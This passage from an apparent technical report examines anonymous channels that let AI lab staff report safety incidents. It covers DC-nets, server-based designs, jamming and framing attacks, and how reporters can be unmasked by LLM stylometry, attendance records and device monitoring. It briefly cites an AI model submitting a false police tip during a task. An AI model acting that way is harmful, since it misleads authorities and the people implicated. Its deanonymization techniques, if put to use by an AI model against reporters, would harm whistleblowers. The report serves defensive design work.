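where *g* and *h* are public. For every possible key there is an *r* that gives the same *c*, so even unlimited computing power can't extract the key from the commitment. But a member who wanted to claim a different key later would have to find another matching pair of numbers, which means calculating a discrete logarithm. Each member signs the commitments they share, so nobody can deny them afterward.

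Multiplying a member's commitments together gives a commitment to the sum of that member's keys. The member can then prove that an announcement contains only keys, without revealing any of them. The commitments of the whole group should multiply to 1, because each key appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If they don't, the members publish their individual commitments and signatures, which show who cheated without revealing the keys.

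The scheme doesn't need reservations either, because it resolves collisions by averaging. Suppose three members send the numbers 10, 20 and 60 at once. Each also sends a 1, so the group receives a count of 3 and a total of 90, which gives an average of 30. Members whose numbers are below the average send again, and the group receives a count of 2 and a total of 30. Subtracting this total from the first reveals the 60. The new average is 15, so only the 10 is sent in the third and last round, and subtraction reveals the 20.

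D could disrupt this by changing numbers partway through. Each member therefore attaches an either/or proof that they are sending nothing or the same message as before. If a collision still doesn't split, the members choose at random whether to resend, which separates the honest messages from the bad ones after a few rounds. The group can then ask everyone to prove that they didn't send a bad one.

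This scheme suits incident reports better than the others because someone who learned to calculate discrete logarithms in 2040 could forge old proofs but still couldn't tell who wrote a report. That holds only if members have exchanged truly random keys, and Franck and van de Graaf say secure key agreement is the main practical problem left.

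## What changes when a few servers run the channel?

Dissent and Verdict can trace saboteurs among 1,000 members because a few servers combine the data. With servers, members also don't need a key for every colleague, a laptop that is off no longer spoils a round, and newer designs throw out a saboteur's data before it does any damage. But the server operators can identify a reporter if enough of them collude, and in most designs any one of them can stop the channel.

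### Two servers and a random pad

The simplest version needs two servers with separate operators. A member who wants to report makes up a random string as long as the report, called a pad. The member sends the pad to one server, and the XOR of the pad and the report to the other. Members with nothing to report send the same pad to both. Suppose B's report is again 010011:

| Member | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
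|---|---|---|
| A | 011010 | 011010 |
| B | 101110 | 111101 |
| C | 110001 | 110001 |
| D | 000111 | 000111 |
| XOR of the column | 000010 | 010001 |

Each server publishes the XOR of everything it received. Every pad except B's went into both totals unchanged, so XORing the totals, 000010 and 010001, cancels those pads and leaves B's report, 010011.

Neither server can tell who reported, because each receives one random-looking string from every member. But if the two operators compare their data, they will see that only B's strings differ. B's anonymity therefore depends on at least one operator refusing to share. With more servers, B splits the report into more strings, and all the operators would have to pool their data to identify B. Cryptographers use the term anytrust for the assumption that at least one server is honest, though members don't need to know which. *ZIPNet* (Rosenberg,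 Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel that can use hundreds of servers.

In Chaum's channel, if one person's laptop is off, the keys they share with colleagues don't cancel. With servers, D alone supplies both copies of D's pad. If D's laptop is off, neither server receives anything from D, and everyone else's pads still cancel. The servers do have to compare lists of whose data they received and leave out anyone whose data reached only one of them.

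However, the servers must not continue with too few people. If an employer cut off everyone except B and a few of its own accomplices, any report would have to come from B. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore require an honest server to stop the round when attendance falls below a minimum. In a group of 40 with 10 corrupt members, a minimum of 30 ensures that at least 20 honest members take part.

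This version does not by itself prevent jamming. D can add noise to the result by sending unrelated strings to the two servers, and neither server can trace the noise to its source.

### Rejecting bad data before combining it

*Spectrum* (Newman, Servan-Schreiber and Devadas, 2022) solves this problem with a test called blind access control. Only the owner of a slot can write to it, and the servers can enforce this without learning who the owner is.

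The test treats messages as numbers and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, as a clock wraps around at 12. B's slot has a number α that only B knows. To send a message *m*, B computes a tag, *t* = α*m*. B splits the message into two random-looking parts that add up to *m*, splits the tag in the same way, and sends each server one part of each. To check whether α*m* − *t* is zero, each server calculates its own share of that expression, and then they add the two results.

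Here is a small example that wraps around at 101, with α = 7, a message of 12 and a tag of 84:

| | Part of the message | Part of the tag | 7 × message part − tag part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 50 | 30 | 17 |
| Server 2 | 63 | 54 | 84 |
| Sum | 12 | 84 | 0 |

Members with nothing to report send parts of a zero message and a zero tag. These pass the test for any α, so members can take part without knowing B's secret number. But to put a 5 in B's slot, D needs the tag 35, which D can only guess. A guess has a 1 in 101 chance of working here, and about 1 in 2^128 with numbers of the size Newman and colleagues recommend.

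In the example, the servers know that α is 7, so a corrupt server could tell D, who could then jam B's slot with valid tags. Spectrum prevents this by giving the servers only *g*^α, from which they can't work out α. Each server raises *g*^α to the power of its message part and divides by *g* to the power of its tag part. The product of the two results is 1 only if the tag is right.

A channel with many slots normally needs a separate string for each. Spectrum avoids this with a distributed point function, a pair of short keys that the servers expand into two long lists. The lists cancel in every slot except one, and neither key alone shows which slot that is. With about a million slots, each key takes 325 bytes on top of the message. If there are more than two servers, Spectrum has to use a less efficient method, and the keys grow to 64 kilobytes.

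B also has to give the servers *g*^α without revealing whose slot it belongs to, which already requires an anonymous channel. Newman and colleagues suggest sending the keys once through a slower anonymous system, since the keys are small and members can keep them indefinitely. Li and colleagues object that this leaves an essential step unspecified, and their own design, Pepper, includes that step. A lab could have every member register a slot when the group forms, so registering would not suggest someone had something to report.

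More slots mean more work for the servers. Newman and colleagues calculate from their tests that two ordinary cloud servers could publish a one-megabyte document among 10,000 users in 50 seconds. When Li and colleagues tested Spectrum with 2,048 slots and 100 users, a file of that size took 49 minutes. Pepper took 11 minutes for the same size and 33 seconds for a 100-kilobyte file. Any of these speeds would be fast enough for a written report with a few pages of logs attached.

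### How a server could frame a reporter

Discarding bad data can let a corrupt server identify who wrote a report. In a plain DC-net, a server that leaves out one member's data ruins the round for everybody. In a system that rejects bad data, a corrupt server can tamper with the data of one member, B, so that it fails the test. The honest server then treats B as a saboteur, and both servers discard B's data. If a report that the corrupt server's operator was expecting fails to appear, B must have written it.

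Newman and colleagues call this the audit attack, and show that two earlier designs, Riposte and Express, are vulnerable to it. If 10 of 40 members are corrupt, a server that frames one of the other 30 at random has a 1 in 30 chance of picking the reporter. If the channel runs once a day and the reporter keeps resending, the server can frame each of the 30 in turn within a month, without the honest server being sure that anything is wrong.

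Their remedy, BlameGame, makes every server answer for what it received:

1. B's device encrypts each server's part with that server's public key, then sends all the encrypted parts to all the servers.
2. If the test fails, each server publishes the part it decrypted, with a proof that it decrypted it correctly.
3. The servers repeat the test on the published parts. If it fails again, B sent bad data, and they drop it.
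4. If the test now passes, or if a server's proof is missing or wrong, a server has cheated, and the honest servers stop the channel.

The operator of a corrupt server can still try once to identify the reporter by framing a member. The published parts reveal what that member sent, so if the member is the reporter, the operator finds out just before the honest servers stop. With one report among 30 honest members, a random choice succeeds 1 time in 30. Those are the same odds as guessing, but the operator learns whether the guess was right. A manager who already suspected three people could use an accomplice's server to test one of them, with a 1 in 3 chance of confirming the suspicion.

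Saboteurs among the staff can't cause much delay by triggering BlameGame, because checking a decryption takes only tens of microseconds. Spectrum therefore keeps working however many members are corrupt, as long as every server follows the rules. The channel can now be jammed by either of two operators instead of any of 1,000 members, and an operator who stops it can't hide among the staff.

### What happens when a server fails

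Later designs make different choices about whom to trust:

| Design | Anonymity holds if | If a member sends bad data | If a server stops or cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | One server is honest | Servers reject it | The channel stops |
| *PriFi* | One outside server is honest | The office relay traces the member afterward | The channel stops |
| ZIPNet | One server is honest | Trusted hardware prevents it | The round fails |
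| Pepper | One of a pair of servers is honest | Servers reject it | The sender moves to another pair |
| Blinder | Fewer than a quarter of servers are malicious | Servers reject it | Delivery can continue within the same limit, but isn't certain |
| DumboMix | Fewer than a third of servers are malicious | It fills only that member's place in the list | Delivery continues within the same limit |

Only DumboMix guarantees delivery when some servers misbehave. Blinder can recover from misbehaving servers, but it doesn't guarantee that every message gets through. The other four can detect a failure and sometimes identify which server caused it, but somebody then has to repair or replace that server.

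*PriFi* is the closest of these to a lab's circumstances. Its designers, who worked with data from the International Committee of the Red Cross, wanted to protect people from eavesdroppers on their own organization's network. A relay, such as the office router, combines data from the members and from outside servers called guards, each of which shares a key with every member. The guards' data doesn't depend on anyone's message, so they can send it ahead of time and be in distant countries without slowing the network. Even an employer who controls the relay can't identify a sender if at least one guard is honest. The relay has to repeat the setup whenever someone joins or leaves, but in a test with people moving around, the network was still available 99.82% of the time.

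ZIPNet moves the defense against jamming onto the members' devices. It uses trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that runs approved code and can prove to others that it is running that code. The code won't write in another member's slot, and it limits how many messages each device can send in a given period, so D can't clog the channel with valid messages either.

Attackers have broken hardware of this kind several times, and Rosenberg and colleagues designed ZIPNet to survive that. If D breaks the hardware in D's own laptop, D can jam the channel but learns nobody else's secrets. Everyone can see the damage because each message carries a fingerprint that no longer matches. The members' anonymity depends only on the servers. One practical difficulty is that Intel no longer includes the prototype's hardware in consumer machines. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the checks phones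 use to confirm that an app is genuine might be enough.

ZIPNet's servers need few resources, partly because separate machines called aggregators combine the members' data first. A server handles about 84 more bytes per round for each additional member with nothing to report. The aggregators can't read who sent what from the data, but an employer should not run them. If the minimum attendance is low enough to allow for ordinary absences, an aggregator could drop one person at a time and see whose absence makes a report disappear, much as in the audit attack.

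A round also fails if any server is down. If 100 servers are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all of them are up in 37% of rounds. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how many servers any such scheme can use.

Pepper runs many independent pairs of servers, so a sender can abandon a faulty pair and start again with another. This is practical on a large public network, but it has the same weakness as moving between groups in Herbivore. Suppose a quarter of the operators are corrupt and a directory pairs them at random. Both operators are honest in 9 out of 16 pairs, and both are corrupt in 1 out of 16. If corrupt operators stop every pair they only half control, both operators are corrupt in 1 out of 10 of the pairs that still work. Li and colleagues leave open exactly how to form the pairs.

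### Designs that keep delivering

Blinder (2020) splits each member's data among at least five servers and can recover from malicious ones if they make up less than a quarter of the total. The usual objection to Blinder is its cost. Newman and colleagues estimate that publishing a gigabyte among 10,000 users would cost $250,000 with Blinder on ordinary processors, compared with $6.84 with Spectrum. At Blinder's rate, a 2,000-byte report would cost about 50 cents.

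Blinder's reliability is a more serious concern. Cho, Dittmer and colleagues, in *Rabbit-Mix*, say that Blinder has a non-negligible chance of failure, which their design removes. They describe Rabbit-Mix as the first practical protocol of its type to deliver every message, given a strong honest majority of servers. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DumboMix*, say that Blinder may also publish a non-negligible share of messages without shuffling them, which is a serious fault because Blinder relies on shuffling to hide who sent what.

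DumboMix guarantees that every message comes out in random order as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, even if network delays are unpredictable. Tolerating unpredictable delays is useful because the protocol never has to distinguish a malicious server from a slow one. Tang and colleagues tested it with 4 to 31 servers, and it shuffled 1,024 messages 37 to 66 times as fast as Rabbit-Mix.

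The limits on protocols without an honest majority now apply to the servers instead of the staff. With DumboMix, even 30 saboteurs among 40 members couldn't stop a report if more than two-thirds of the servers were honest. Langowski, Servan-Schreiber and Devadas also promise availability to honest users in Trellis, a mix network that identifies and removes malicious parties. They suggest it could work at the scale of a single enterprise.

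### Unmasking and blocking

A channel can keep working after losing a server if each member's data is split into pieces across the servers, so that any *k* of the *m* servers can decode the result. The trade-off is the same as when members hold the pieces themselves. Any *k* servers can unmask a reporter by colluding, and any *m* − *k* + 1 can block a report by not responding.

The two numbers always add up to *m* + 1. The table shows the choices for five servers. Its last two columns assume, for illustration, that each operator has a 10% chance of being willing to collude and that each server is offline 1% of the time, all independently.

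| Servers needed (*k*) | Colluding servers that can unmask | Silent servers that can block | Chance that enough would collude | Chance that a round fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100,000 |

Requiring three servers out of five protects a reporter hardly better than requiring two out of two, where the chance of collusion would be 1 in 100. Incident reporting calls for a high *k*, the number of servers required, because a failed round delays a report by a day, while an unmasked reporter may lose a career. With *k* = 5, accidents would spoil about 18 daily rounds a year, which is tolerable. A single hostile operator is a larger worry, because it could block every round until someone replaced it. Requiring only four of the five servers prevents this and weakens anonymity only modestly.

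Adding servers can raise both the number needed to unmask a reporter and the number needed to block a report. With nine servers and *k* = 5, both numbers are five. This helps only if the additional operators are as independent and trustworthy as the original five.

Servers that send false pieces are harder to cope with than servers that send nothing, because everyone can see when a piece is missing but a false piece looks like any other. Suppose *k* = 3 and one of five servers sends a false piece. The four honest pieces agree with one another, so the group can identify the false one and ignore it. If two servers send false pieces, the three honest pieces are too few to show which ones are false. In general, surviving *s* silent servers takes *k* + *s* servers, and correcting *e* false pieces takes *k* + 2*e*, so five servers with *k* = 3 can tolerate two silent servers but only one that sends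 a false piece.

DumboMix's limit fits this formula. With 31 servers and 10 liars, *k* can be as high as 11, because 11 + 20 = 31. But 11 colluding servers could then unmask a reporter, whereas an anytrust channel with 31 servers would protect the reporter even if 30 colluded. Blinder tolerates fewer liars for its size because its servers test members' data by multiplying pieces together, and decoding a product takes more pieces.

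Commitments like those of Franck and van de Graaf could narrow the gap. If members published commitments to their pieces, anyone could check a server's total against them. A false total could then be treated as missing, and the channel would need spare servers only to make up for missing totals.

### Who would run the servers?

Operators are interchangeable in the arithmetic, but the ones a lab's staff would have to choose from would have different reasons to collude or to block reports.

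Several labs could run servers for each other's staff. A rival lab has the engineers to do this and no reason to protect a competitor's reputation. But the labs share an interest in keeping incidents out of the news, and they could combine the secrets they hold and tell each other who filed reports. Staff would also need to encrypt their reports for a chosen reader, or a rival could learn about an unfixed security hole.

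A regulator wants reports to arrive, and blocking them would cause a scandal. But a prosecutor investigating a leak might also want a sender's name, and could ask a court to order every operator in the country to hand over its data. *PriFi* proposes spreading the guards across jurisdictions for this reason. Operators can also delete each round's data so that there is less to hand over. ZIPNet's devices and servers replace their shared keys after every round, so keys seized later don't expose earlier rounds. However, members can't check that an operator has deleted the old keys.

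A union would be on the reporter's side, but might have to pay someone else to run its server. If the union and the regulator both rented machines from the same cloud company, that company might be able to combine their data. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that decentralized systems tend to end up with the cheapest hosts. An outside evaluator, which tests a lab's models, would understand the reports and have its own technical staff, but it may depend on the lab for contracts and access.

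The lab should not run a server. In an anytrust channel, an additional server can't weaken anyone's anonymity, even if the lab owns it, but it would let the lab shut down the channel. With a lower *k*, the lab would also hold one of the pieces needed to unmask a reporter.

It is debatable whether a channel run by a few servers still avoids relying on a trusted recipient. Rosenberg and colleagues say that a scheme limited to two servers is "not much better than a simple trusted third party", because compromising both operators exposes everyone. Adding servers makes this less likely, but somebody still has to choose the operators, and if enough of them collude, they can identify every reporter without leaving any sign of it. In Chaum's channel, only the reporter's own colleagues could do that, and in a fully connected group all of them would have to collude.

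No single operator in an anytrust channel can do what a hotline manager can. One operator can't learn who sent a report, or alter it unnoticed if the reporter signs the text with the slot's private key. An operator can stop a round, and the one that publishes its total last may be able to read an unencrypted report first. But all the members will see which server failed to answer, whereas a hotline manager can close a case quietly.

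A group of servers therefore replaces the single trusted recipient, and a reporter needs to trust only one of their operators. Colleagues don't have to agree on which one. In *PriFi*, each member's device checks that at least one guard server its owner trusts has signed the order of the slots, so one engineer can rely on the union's server while another relies on the regulator's in the same round.

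## What could still identify a reporter inside a lab?

Even if every server operator is honest, the channel hides only which device sent a report, and the text may still show who wrote it. Feigenbaum and Ford distinguish this network-level anonymity from personal anonymity, and point out that no system can give personal anonymity to people whose messages reveal who they are. Chaum's theorem likewise covers only what colluders can learn from the announcements, not from reading the report.

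### How many people could have written it

Suppose all 400 members of a lab's channel take part in a round, and B reports that a team skipped a safety test. Only six people knew about it, so a manager who knows who they are has a 1 in 6 chance of guessing the author, or 1 in 4 if two of the six are accomplices. A manager who also remembers that one of the remaining four objected to skipping the test will suspect that person first.

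Leaving names out of a report doesn't guarantee the reporter's anonymity. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) warn in *A False Sense of Privacy* that text without explicit identifiers can still contain enough detail to identify people. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well an AI agent could identify people from such details. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarized their posts, removed the direct identifiers and had the agent search the web for each person. It correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

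People who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who are trying to hide, but a manager with six suspects doesn't have to search the whole web. In a task closer to the manager's, *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) gave models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors. When all five worked on similar problems, the best model ranked the right author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Twenty graduate researchers scored 11%, which is worse than guessing, so they are a poor benchmark. When the other four candidates came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlist, which averaged about two names, included the true author 84% of the time, compared with 51% to 62% when they came from the same field.

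Six people with different jobs would probably be easier to tell apart from their reports than six who do the same job. For example, a report that goes into detail about network permissions points to the engineer who set them up.

The simplest defense is to write less. In the Philadelphia case, an employee could have written "Check what Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police website on July 18" and left investigators to find the rest in the company's records. B could also wait until more people have heard about the incident. If 60 people know instead of six, the anonymity set is ten times as large, but whatever B wants to stop may continue in the meantime.

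### Writing style

A manager could also compare the report's style with the suspects' other writing, and language models have recently become much better at this. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without a list of suspects, writing samples or web access. Their largest test used 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

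Many researchers at AI labs write for the same conferences, so they are probably among the easiest people to identify this way. The models are also improving fast. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for a model released less than two months earlier. An employer could keep an anonymous report and try again with each new model.

These models rely on having seen the author's writing in training. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, but for none by people it rated as unknown. An engineer who has published nothing is therefore safer from this attack, but the employer may have years of that engineer's emails and design documents to use as writing samples.

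Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, measured how much writing samples help an agent identify an author. The agent, built on the older model GPT-4.1, had to decide whether a particular journalist had written a news article. Half the test articles were by that journalist. The agent's F1 score, which rewards finding the journalist's articles without wrongly including others, was 0.67 with 10 samples of the journalist's work and 0.83 with 500. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. When the agent had to pick the right journalist out of ten, it scored only 0.36.

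Other results for small groups vary widely. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites an accuracy of about 85% with ten candidates, using film reviews and blog posts. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller open models did little better than chance with 3 to 15 bloggers when they were given only labels for the candidates and no writing to compare. They did better when given writing samples.

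### Does rewriting by a model help?

Having a model rewrite the report makes the reporter harder to identify, but how much harder depends on the text and the instructions. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of some private peer reviews, the share that two leading models could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, the rate at which one of those models named an author fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because the rewriting kept the subject matter.

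A plain paraphrase lowered the score in Zhang and Zhang's test only from 0.83 to 0.76. They then had the agent list the features that had identified the author, and asked a model to change those features. The score fell to 0.56, close to chance. B could do the same before sending a report.

Keeping less of the original style can also help. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to rewrite students' forum posts so that they could be shared for research without exposing the students. The rewrites lowered the risk in every test, even though the attacker had other posts by all the students. On posts from one university, some methods that preserved less of the students' style protected them better. One of these reduced each post to bullet points and an outline of its structure, then had a model write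 a new post from them. Unlike the researchers, B has no reason to preserve any style.

Rewriting probably works because models tend to push everyone toward the same style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three leading models rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features, such as word length and the use of contractions. All three models shifted every feature in the same direction. Matching rewrites to their originals by style then worked 14.3% of the time for one model and hardly better than chance for the other two. A reader could have matched many more, because the events were still the same.

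For staff at an AI lab, the most convenient model for rewriting a report may belong to their employer, and a draft sent to it could end up in the company's logs. *Occluded Oculus* (2026) avoids this by running a model offline and asking it to rewrite the text as an invented person. The model made that person Brazilian more often than any other nationality, which is harmless unless one of the six suspects is Brazilian.

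### Who was online

Channels run by servers can keep working when some members are offline, but this creates another way to find a reporter. If 400 members are each online 90% of the time, about 360 of them could have sent any one report. But if B sends several reports that clearly come from the same author, an observer can rule out anyone who was offline for even one of them. Anyone who can see who is connected, such as a server operator or the people who run the office network, can carry out this attack, which is called an intersection attack.

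After *n* linked reports, the expected number of other members who were online every time is

399 × 0.9^*n*.

The table also shows what happens with 99% attendance, and how many of the other five people who knew about the incident would remain.

| Linked reports | Others always online, 90% attendance | Others always online, 99% attendance | Others who knew and were always online, 90% attendance |
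|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 359 | 395 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 236 | 379 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 49 | 326 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2 | 241 | 0.03 |

With 20 linked reports, there is about a 52% chance that B is the only one of the six who was online every time. Setting a minimum attendance for each round doesn't prevent this, because 360 people can be online in each of the 20 rounds while only 49 people besides B are online in all of them. The figures are calculated as if people were absent independently of one another. But one report sent during a company retreat could rule out everyone who went. Teammates who keep the same hours would protect each other for longer.

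Silence can also help identify a reporter. *Hang With Your Buddies to Resist Intersection Attacks* (Wolinsky, Syta and Ford, 2013) considers an observer who has two equally likely suspects and can predict how often the anonymous author posts. Suppose the suspects are A and B, and investigators ask a question of a reporter who replies on 80% of the days they are online. If no reply comes on two days when A was online and B was not, the probability that A is the reporter falls from 50% to about 4%, and the probability that it is B rises to about 96%.

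The strictest remedy is to publish nothing unless everyone is online, as happens in Chaum's original channel when every pair shares a key. With 400 members and 90% attendance, that would practically never happen. Wolinsky and colleagues designed a system called Buddies that offers less drastic options:

- Publish once a day, and count everyone who connects at any time that day. This delays a report by up to a day.
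- Hold messages for a while when a regular member goes offline, in case they come back.
- Set a minimum for the number of people who could be the author, and block any message that would take it lower. With a minimum of 100 and 90% attendance, B could send about 13 messages before the system blocked nearly everything else.
- Put members into groups and treat the whole group as absent if anyone in it is. An observer then can't use attendance to tell the group's members apart. But with groups of ten, B's group would be complete only about 35% of the time.

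Buddies reduces the last of these drawbacks by splitting members into groups only after some go offline. It can also group the least reliable members together, which benefits other members but not a reporter with a bad connection.

Improving attendance is an easier solution. The channel only needs members' devices to be online, so an app could run unattended. If that raised attendance from 90% to 99%, B would still have about 326 others for cover after 20 reports. Feigenbaum and Ford think long-lasting pseudonyms may be feasible only where people have a reason to keep their devices online.

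### Work laptops and private phones

An employer that manages its staff's laptops can install software that records what staff type, so it could read a report before it enters the channel. It could also copy the secret keys stored on the laptops. Any member whose laptop is monitored this closely therefore counts as corrupt.

Monitoring work laptops also affects people who use their own devices. Suppose 350 of the 400 members take part on work laptops and 50 on private phones. If the employer can see that none of the laptops sent the report, the anonymity set shrinks to 50. If B uses a private phone and the other five people who knew about the incident all use work laptops, the employer can identify B without breaking into the phone.

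Feigenbaum and Ford describe Nymix, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and runs the browser in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that has no access to the real one's network address. They designed it after attackers used malicious websites to make Tor users' browsers reveal their real addresses. Starting a work laptop this way would also bypass monitoring software in its normal operating system. But an employer can block USB startup, or notice that a laptop has stopped reporting to the IT department.

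A private phone on a home or mobile connection is safer, though it makes evidence harder to attach. Copying logs from a work laptop to a phone can leave a trace and may break confidentiality rules. B would often do better to tell investigators where the logs are.

Membership in the channel can also help identify a reporter. The FBI once identified a Harvard student who had sent a bomb threat through Tor, in effect by checking who on Harvard's network was using Tor at the time. A voluntary reporting channel could expose its members similarly. If 100 of the 400 staff join, and only two of the six who knew about the incident are among them, the anonymity set is two. Joining just after an incident would look especially suspicious. People who refuse to join rule themselves out as the author of any report, which leaves less cover for everyone else. A manager could therefore weaken the channel just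 by discouraging people from using it.

The lab could avoid this by enrolling everyone on their first day, before they have anything to report. Using work laptops would be easy but would let the employer read everything. Requiring staff to install the app on their own phones would be intrusive, and some would refuse. The lab could instead pay for a small separate device for each person to keep at home, set up by a union or another outside group. Keeping the device plugged in all the time would also help with attendance.

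### False reports and follow-up questions

A report from a member can still be false, so D can invent an incident and stay as well hidden as B. D could even make the report look like someone else's work. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For 74 of the 166 users it knew best, it attributed at least one of the fakes to the user being imitated. A manager who relied on this kind of evidence could punish the wrong employee. That could also happen with genuine texts, because about one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers was wrong even when it reported a confidence of 25% or more.

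Investigators should therefore treat an anonymous report as a lead to check against records. Other witnesses can help, but D might pose as several people. Dissent gives each member one slot key per session, so reports signed with two different keys from the same session must come from two members. Ten corrupt members could still invent an incident and all claim to have witnessed it.

Follow-up questions are often the best way to test a report. Investigators post them for every member to see, and B signs the answers with a digital pseudonym, so D can't answer in B's place. In Dissent and Verdict, the key for B's slot can serve as the pseudonym until the session ends.

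The most convincing answers are often the most revealing. If each answer contains something that only half the remaining suspects could have known, six answers narrow 400 people to about six. Waidner's defense prevents an investigator from secretly sending different questions to different members, but an investigator working with the manager can still ask everyone a question that only one suspect could answer. B has to judge whether each question is safe to answer, and sometimes refuse.

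Each reply also adds to the attendance record and provides more text to analyze. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words, but 43% of those over 4,000. Investigators can better protect the reporter by sending ten questions at once than by sending one a day for ten days. With 90% attendance, about 323 other people would have been online for both an initial report and a single reply, compared with about 125 for an initial report and ten separate replies.

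Once investigators have what they need, B can stop using the key and create a new one for any later incident. But if the old and new messages share a recognizable style, an observer can tell that one person wrote them all and still combine the attendance records.

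## How long could saboteurs or absences hold up a report?

If the group can trace and remove saboteurs, each can hold up a report only once. Five saboteurs would delay a report by between two minutes and five days, depending on how the channel runs, and most incident reports can wait that long. Absent colleagues are a bigger problem in a channel that needs data from every member, because in a large group somebody is nearly always away. The employer can do the most harm, since it can shut the channel down.

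### Counting the delay

Suppose a group has *f* saboteurs, needs time *T* to trace one of them after a spoiled round, and starts a round every *R*. The saboteurs do best by jamming one at a time, because tracing might expose everyone who jammed the same round. Each of them costs the group the tracing time or the wait for the next round, whichever is longer, so the longest possible delay is

*f* × (the larger of *R* and *T*).

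If a new round can start as soon as tracing ends, the delay per saboteur depends only on *T*. Dissent's accusation shuffle takes 60 minutes with 1,000 members, so five saboteurs can block the channel for five hours. Tracing takes 26 seconds in Verdict's hybrid mode, so five saboteurs can block the channel for about two minutes. If the channel runs once a day, they can delay a report by up to five days with either method.

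Saboteurs can also choose when to cause those days of delay. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues warn that infiltrators could sacrifice themselves one after another to block a group's communications just before a mass protest. At a lab, five saboteurs could follow the protocol for a year and then jam the channel in the week before a release.

Saboteurs can delay a report for longer in a larger group. If 2.5% of members are saboteurs, a group of 200 has five of them and a group of 1,000 has 25. Each one may also take longer to trace. If tracing one saboteur takes 12 minutes with 200 members and an hour with 1,000, the total delay rises from one hour to 25 hours.

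The formula assumes that every spoiled round exposes a saboteur. If only half do, five saboteurs delay a report by ten days on average instead of five. It also assumes that no new saboteurs arrive. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues point out that infiltrators who join faster than the group can trace them may be able to shut a channel down permanently. Ordinary hiring is too slow for that. A lab that hires 300 people a year, 2% of them saboteurs, would lose six daily rounds a year to newcomers.

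### How long can a report wait?

A five-day delay would have made little difference to a report about the false tip in Philadelphia, which Anthropic took 72 days to notice. Investigations also tend to be slow, and SB 53 requires companies to update an anonymous reporter only once a month. But an employee might learn at nine in the morning that a model due for release at five that afternoon has failed a safety test. The table shows how many saboteurs it would take to block every attempt to report this before the release, and how many to block a less urgent report for a month.

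| How the channel runs | Delay from 5 saboteurs | Saboteurs needed to block it for 8 hours | Saboteurs needed to block it for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New round after 26 seconds of tracing | 2 minutes | About 1,100 | About 100,000 |
| New round after 60 minutes of tracing | 5 hours | 8 | 720 |
| One round a day | 5 days | 1 at most | 30 |

Even without saboteurs, a channel that runs once a day is a poor way to send the urgent warning, because two times out of three no round falls within the eight hours. With fast tracing and frequent rounds, holding up the warning would take more saboteurs than there are people in a group of 1,000.

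A lab could keep its daily rounds and add an alarm for emergencies. The yes-or-no protocol that saboteurs can't suppress needs very little data, so the group could run it every hour and hold an extra reporting round whenever the answer was yes. Saboteurs could answer yes every time, but this would only give the reporter more rounds to use. However, a missing laptop also produces a yes.

### When somebody is away

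In a channel where every pair of members shares a key, one absence spoils the round. If each of *n* members is online 99% of the time, and their absences are independent, everyone is present in a fraction 0.99^*n* of rounds:

| Members | Rounds with everyone present | Average wait with one round a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 1.5 days |
| 200 | 13% | 7.5 days |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 63 years |

With 200 members, ordinary absences would therefore hold up a report for longer, on average, than five saboteurs could. With 1,000 members, the channel would practically never work. To complete 90% of rounds, each person would have to be offline for less than an hour a year. People tend to be away at the same time, such as around holidays, which concentrates the failures in fewer rounds, but the channel still wouldn't work for a group of 1,000.

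Servers largely solve the problem of absent members because they can leave them out. A channel without servers can take a roll call at the start of each round and use only the keys shared between members who answer. A round then fails only if someone answers but drops out before announcing. If this happens to one device in 10,000 each round, a group of 1,000 completes about 90% of its rounds.

The roll call also helps with a problem of evidence. Without one, the group can't tell a silent saboteur from a colleague whose laptop is off. It has to decide how many absences to forgive, and none of the obvious rules works well:

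- If it removes people after three missed rounds in a year, 71% of honest members will be gone within the year, even with 99% attendance.
- If it removes them only after two missed rounds in a row, two saboteurs can take turns staying silent and block every round forever.
- If it allows two missed rounds a month, five saboteurs can spoil ten of the month's 30 rounds without any penalty.

Silence after a roll call is much more suspicious. If honest members miss one round in 10,000, removing anyone who drops out twice in a year would wrongly remove, on average, fewer than one person from a group of 1,000. Each saboteur could spoil two daily rounds instead of one, so five could delay a report by ten days. But someone with bad Wi-Fi would drop out far more often than average, and the group would probably remove them.

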